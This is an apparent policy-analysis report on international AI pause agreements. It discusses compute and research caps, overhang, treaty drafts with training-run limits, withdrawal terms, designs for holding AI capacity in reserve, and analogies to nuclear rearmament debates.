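A cap on chips does not cover methods that researchers discover outside the agreement. Gan's two countries stop capability research completely, whereas in the simple model a frozen stock of chips gains capacity because research continues. To keep breakout times from shrinking, an agreement would have to limit both chips and research. The limit on chips would be much easier to verify, since inspectors can count them.

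Kaplan's figures have made some observers less confident in chip limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) argued that if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. A second commenter concluded that hidden projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that the pause could not last as long. A third replied that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, perhaps not the strongest, and guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations. These are quick reactions, but even if that guess is right, a run of 10^24 operations could match the model within a little over three years if the compute required falls sixfold each year.

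### What happens when a pause ends

Unused capacity that builds up during a pause is often called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a two-year pause delays everything by two years, or developers might catch up with where they would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between, and the outcome depends partly on how much chip buying and research continued during the pause.

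A fast restart isn't necessarily more dangerous. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan adds up a developer's monthly risk of catastrophe over time. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to this total while the developer waits, but later reduces it by 0.201 because the developer restarts with more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level. Gan notes that the result could reverse if risk rises more than proportionally with speed. The AI Futures Project also warns that unused compute could bring a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends.

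Historical evidence for overhang is mixed. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a discussion on LessWrong, covers warship tonnage from 1865 to 2011, including the years of the naval treaties in the 1920s and 1930s. The US navy seems to have caught up after its interwar pause, and the Italian navy may have done so, but the other great powers show no such pattern. Navies are also a mild test of what could happen in AI. An idle shipyard could resume work with the docks and steel it had before, but the steel needed to build a given ship did not fall to a sixth of the previous year's amount every year.

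## Treaty drafts and policy proposals: ways to hold AI capacity in reserve

A government that joins an AI pause needs to know which chips, factories and skills it may keep. Published proposals differ widely. One would have European states build up latent capacity, while the strictest would make a country surrender its AI chips before leaving the agreement. None is in force, and all rest on assumptions about how long chips last and how quickly a state could resume AI development.

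### A European reserve for emergencies

Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier. They cite an estimate that a fully independent set of European digital technologies would take $300 billion and ten years. But buying AI only from foreign companies would leave Europe with no fallback if a supplier cut it off. They therefore want Europe to be able to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, either by adapting an open-weight model or by training its own below the frontier.

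A few willing countries would start, since waiting for the whole continent to agree could take too long. Each would bring a national centre of open-source expertise, such as the AI company Mistral in France. Together they would need five things:

- a permanent laboratory that regularly adapts and distils the best open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does with Llama and Qwen
- shared datasets, and enough computing power on their own soil for serious training
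- people with experience of every stage of the work, from preparing data to safety testing
- government offices that buy some open-source AI and often switch suppliers, so that they could do it under pressure
- an agreed trigger for building the emergency model

Ward-Jackson and McBride compare the trigger to NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They suggest three possible triggers: sudden export restrictions, the loss of access to models that critical sectors use, and divergence in regulation. The first two would happen on specific dates, but regulations diverge over years, and each government would probably see the crisis point differently. The main harm from a false alarm would be wasted money. A European emergency model would break no treaty and threaten nobody, so the coalition could safely act early, unlike a government considering building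 a nuclear bomb.

Ward-Jackson and McBride write that these investments "are not idle reserves". The engineers who adapt models would do useful work for the economy in peacetime, and small European companies could compete for government contracts. Rokkasho and Los Alamos both lost skills during long interruptions, which supports the case for keeping engineers at work. The argument is weaker for chips, because chips already in use cannot train an emergency model. The coalition would need either spare chips or a list of services to suspend.

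Obsolescence is much less of a problem for a laboratory that aims below the frontier. If it starts from the latest open-weight model, it is only about half a year behind before doing any large training run of its own. If companies stopped publishing such models, the laboratory might still be able to improve the last one it downloaded by using better methods on the same chips. The plan is weakest in cybersecurity, where attackers may have newer AI.

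### Two drafts of a halt

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead their agreement, and each could veto its decisions. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would give the work to a new international agency, overseen by a council of fifteen countries. The training limits are the same in both:

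| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval and possible monitoring |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Under the last rule, a state with a stored model could run it and adapt it slightly, but could not use it as a shortcut to a much better one. For runs in the middle band, Scher and colleagues would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Under the book's draft, thirty days without a response from the agency would count as approval, unless it had asked for more time.

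Both drafts would also put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under permanent supervision. Countries would have 120 days to move these chips to sites they had declared to inspectors. The threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24 if they ran efficiently at 8-bit precision. At the same speed, a reserve of 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in a little over a day. Owners could go on running existing models, but would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not tell what they were doing.

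Research restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that without these restrictions, better methods would let ever smaller clusters train dangerous models, until inspectors had to monitor home computers. Since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work.

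Over several decades, such restrictions might produce something like the "uninvention" that MacKenzie and Spinardi described for nuclear weapons. Engineers could still practise on small approved training runs, but nobody would have recent experience of a very large one. The loss would probably be less complete than it could be for warhead design, because the written methods would survive and AI models able to explain them might too.

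Neither draft would quickly remove the hardware part of latent capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips could make breakout time too short for other countries to intervene. If the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild both. They would keep the chips anyway, because people benefit from existing AI and inspectors could monitor its use. Member countries would therefore have latent capacity almost automatically, in data centres that customers pay for.

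### Why the drafts restrict factories more than chips

Under both drafts, members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval if inspectors tracked the chips. This presumption would not cover chip-making equipment. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China would both have to agree to a sale, after considering whether the buyer might leave the agreement.

According to the notes to the treaty draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, AI chips typically last only a few years, so selling them to a country adds to its capacity only temporarily. A chip factory can supply it for many years. The notes warn in particular that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. On this view, the factory is the lasting latent capacity, whereas with plutonium the stockpile itself lasts.

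However, the figure of "a few years" assumes that better chips keep arriving. The drafts would restrict research into better AI chips, so existing chips would become outdated much more slowly and lose value mainly through wear. At Titan's failure rate, about two thirds would still work after ten years. Chip sales would therefore add to a country's capacity for much longer than the notes assume, which weakens the case for being lenient about them. It still makes sense to restrict factories more tightly, because they would also stay useful for longer.

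Scher and colleagues propose a partial remedy that the book's draft lacks. Their council could cap annual production of AI chips at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth but prevents stockpiling. At Titan's failure rate, replacement alone would take only about 5% of the industry's recent output. The factories could still stay busy by using some of the same processes to make smartphone chips, which members could trade freely. Factory staff would keep much of their skill through this commercial work, an advantage that Rokkasho's operators have not had.

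Even a country with its own chip factory would depend on foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The factory would provide latent capacity only as long as these companies kept supplying machines, parts and memory.

### How quickly a country could leave

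Latent capacity has little value to a government that may never lawfully use it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a five-year agreement that could be extended by two years. During that time, a new organisation would work out when countries could safely relax the limits. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice.

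Finke derives the four-month notice period for withdrawal from a scenario in which NATO members and China have limited the size of training runs. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends the same notice period. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

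Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years, START six months and New START three. Japan would have to give three months' notice to leave the NPT. (Finke lists six, but the period in the treaty's Article X is three.)

Construction time is a poor guide to how long the notice period should be for a country that already has data centres. It could switch some of them from serving customers to training within weeks, so only the notice period would delay it, and it could use that time to prepare data and run small tests. Other members would presumably do the same, and all of them would be ready to race on a known date. Finke sees a similar problem with the five-year term, because developers who expected the limits to lapse would prepare in advance. A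 notice period that was right at the start also might not stay right, because construction times may fall, as Finke acknowledges, and Gan's response window shrinks as countries install more chips.

Both MIRI-linked drafts have a twelve-month notice period for withdrawal, but its purpose is very different. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during that year or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could use sanctions, sabotage or military force. Members would therefore have a latent capacity they could never lawfully use. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the NPT and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, including switches that would let China and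 the United States permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

Finke's proposal is more attractive to a government that wants to keep its options open, and Finke argues that countries are more likely to sign an agreement they can leave. But the proposal would give the remaining members less protection if a country left.

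### Four ways to keep a reserve

The table compares four designs for holding AI capacity in reserve. It assumes a price of $30,000 per H100, Titan's failure rate, and a training run of 10^26 operations. The frontier column assumes that other countries are still advancing.

| Design | Upkeep | Against a fixed standard | Relative to a moving frontier | Breakout time | Visibility to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
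| 10,000 stored H100s | About $12 million a year to replace failures | Steady with replacements, and rising if methods improve | About an eighteenth left after three years | About a year | Easy to check if declared, hard to find if hidden |
| Commercial fleet of 100,000 H100s under a training cap | Customers pay most of it | Steady or rising while business is good | Falls behind in training skill even if owners buy new chips | Weeks to convert, then about a month | Sites obvious, use harder to judge |
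| Domestic chip factory | Probably billions of dollars a year | Lasts while the factory runs and suppliers cooperate | Falls unless the owner keeps adopting new processes | A year or more | Factory obvious, output countable |
| Access through an ally | Fees and political concessions | Complete until the ally refuses, then nothing | Keeps pace until the ally refuses | None for using a model, but no means of training one | Little to inspect at home |

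Stored chips would cost about $300 million to buy and relatively little to keep. They suit a fixed target such as running or retraining a "good enough" model. They are the easiest of the four to hide. Ten thousand H100s fit into 1,250 servers, which a warehouse could hold. The notes on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest that intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size, might miss one with 1,000 chips and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. But the services look partly for electricity use, and stored chips use none. If the owner declared the store, inspectors could seal it and check the seals. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

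A commercial fleet offers the quickest way back to training at the lowest public cost, but that speed also makes it the hardest design for other countries to trust. Inspectors can easily find the buildings, but they also need to know what the chips inside are doing. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that a site could serve customers but could not train a large model efficiently. The owner would then have to install faster switches and cables before breaking out, and inspectors might notice the work. A government could also offer these limits voluntarily to show restraint.

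Making chips domestically protects a country against a long embargo, but it would not help a country that needed AI within weeks. An advanced chip spends around three months in production before anyone can package it, install it and train a model on it, so the country would also need a stock of chips. Few countries could afford both, because a leading-edge factory alone costs about $20 billion.

An ally's guarantee is the AI equivalent of the American nuclear umbrella, which Japan relies on while keeping the option to build its own weapons. Of the four designs, it is the only one that keeps up with the frontier without heavy spending by the protected state. If the ally had also joined a pause, it could offer only what the limits allowed. The weakness, which worries Ward-Jackson and McBride, is that the ally can end the arrangement within hours. The ally could make its promise more credible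 by keeping servers and a copy of the model in the protected country, but it would then have to guard against theft of the weights.

A medium-sized country would probably do best to follow Japan and combine two designs. It could use an ally's models for work that needs frontier capability, and keep an open-weight model and enough chips to run it for essential services. If the alliance failed, the country would not match the frontier, but its hospitals and ministries would keep running.

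### The race to rearm

Nuclear strategists have long debated whether latent capacity can keep the peace after disarmament. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan under which an international authority would have run the world's dangerous nuclear plants and spread them among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs, so none would expect to gain much.

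Jonathan Schell developed the idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. States would give up their nuclear weapons but remain ready, within agreed limits, to make them again. A state that secretly rearmed would soon face rearmed opponents. In Schell's phrase, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on "virtual nuclear arsenals" in 1997, described a less drastic version. States would take their weapons apart but keep the components, and could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks.

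The economist Thomas Schelling thought such a world would be more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) argues that if a major war seemed likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, so it would hurry to rearm first. The winner might use its first few weapons to destroy its rivals' nuclear plants, or threaten to use them unless the rivals let inspectors dismantle those plants. Knowing this, each government would also be tempted to attack its rivals' plants before anyone had a weapon. A dozen countries might keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", and any crisis could set them off.

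Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, adds that governments would compete to shorten their rebuilding times and would have to protect the few plants they needed to rearm. Spreading the work over more sites would make it harder to destroy but more expensive, and a programme that produced no weapons might gradually lose its funding.

*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) replies that Schelling overestimates what a handful of bombs can do. Destroying cities has not won wars, and a few nuclear weapons are not very good at defeating armies. Major powers that had agreed to disarm would presumably have accepted this, arranged a swift conventional response to cheating, and improved their relations first. They would still have plans to rearm but would weigh the consequences before acting on them.

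Ford points out that some capacity to rearm is inescapable as long as civil nuclear industries exist, and he distinguishes this from capacity that a state deliberately maintains as a hedge. He thinks the ability to make more weapons could help nuclear-armed states feel safe with smaller arsenals, even if a world without nuclear weapons proves unattainable.

### Would AI powers race too?

Schelling measured latent capacity by a schedule of how many weapons a government could have by each date. For AI, that schedule can change every year, because better methods and growing commercial fleets shorten everyone's breakout time even if no government is trying to shorten it. Plutonium stocks do not shorten breakout time in this way. In this respect, the danger of a race is greater for AI than it was for Schelling's disarmed nuclear powers.

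The advantage of winning the race is less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. A first bomb gives its owner an ability that a disarmed rival lacks, whereas a first model above an agreed limit might be only slightly better than the models everyone already runs. In that case, a government would have less reason to panic about a rival's lead of a few weeks. But if the new model could disable the rival's data centres in a cyberattack, or greatly speed up the development of its own successor, a short lead could matter as much as Schelling feared. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to do either, and a frightened government might assume that its rival already had one.

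Data centres would also be tempting targets. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places, partly because other countries could then disable them more easily if a member cheated. This should help deter cheating, but it would make a surprise attack on an honest member easier. Spreading chips over hundreds of small sites would protect them better but make inspections much harder. Model weights are less vulnerable because a government can hide copies almost anywhere. An attack would therefore be more likely to stop a state from training a new model than to destroy the ones it has.

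Schell's reply works only if the rivals have roughly equal capacity. A state with a blueprint for a training run but no chips cannot deter anyone. The United States has far more AI compute than China, and most countries could not respond in kind. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan dealt with a similar imbalance by deliberately spreading nuclear plants among countries. An AI agreement could do the same with chips or factories, but this would require the United States to help its main rival catch up, and more countries could then break out.

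Bollfrass's argument about improved relations is also weaker for AI. He has in mind countries that disarm after becoming less hostile, whereas Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to sign while still distrusting each other, because both fear superintelligence. That fear might also keep them from racing. If both governments believed that superintelligence would escape anyone's control, neither would expect to benefit from building it first, even if it won the race Schelling described. The danger of a race would return if either government stopped believing this or suspected that the other had.

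Schelling suggested that rivals in a crisis might get out of the race by quickly agreeing to rearm together up to a small, equal level, using the inspectors they already had, though he was not sure this would work. It looks more practical for AI than for bombs. Finke already envisages raising the training limit in steps, so two nervous governments could agree on a somewhat higher limit and let inspectors watch both sides' training runs. They would give up part of the pause, and they would share the risk that models just above the old limit were already dangerous.
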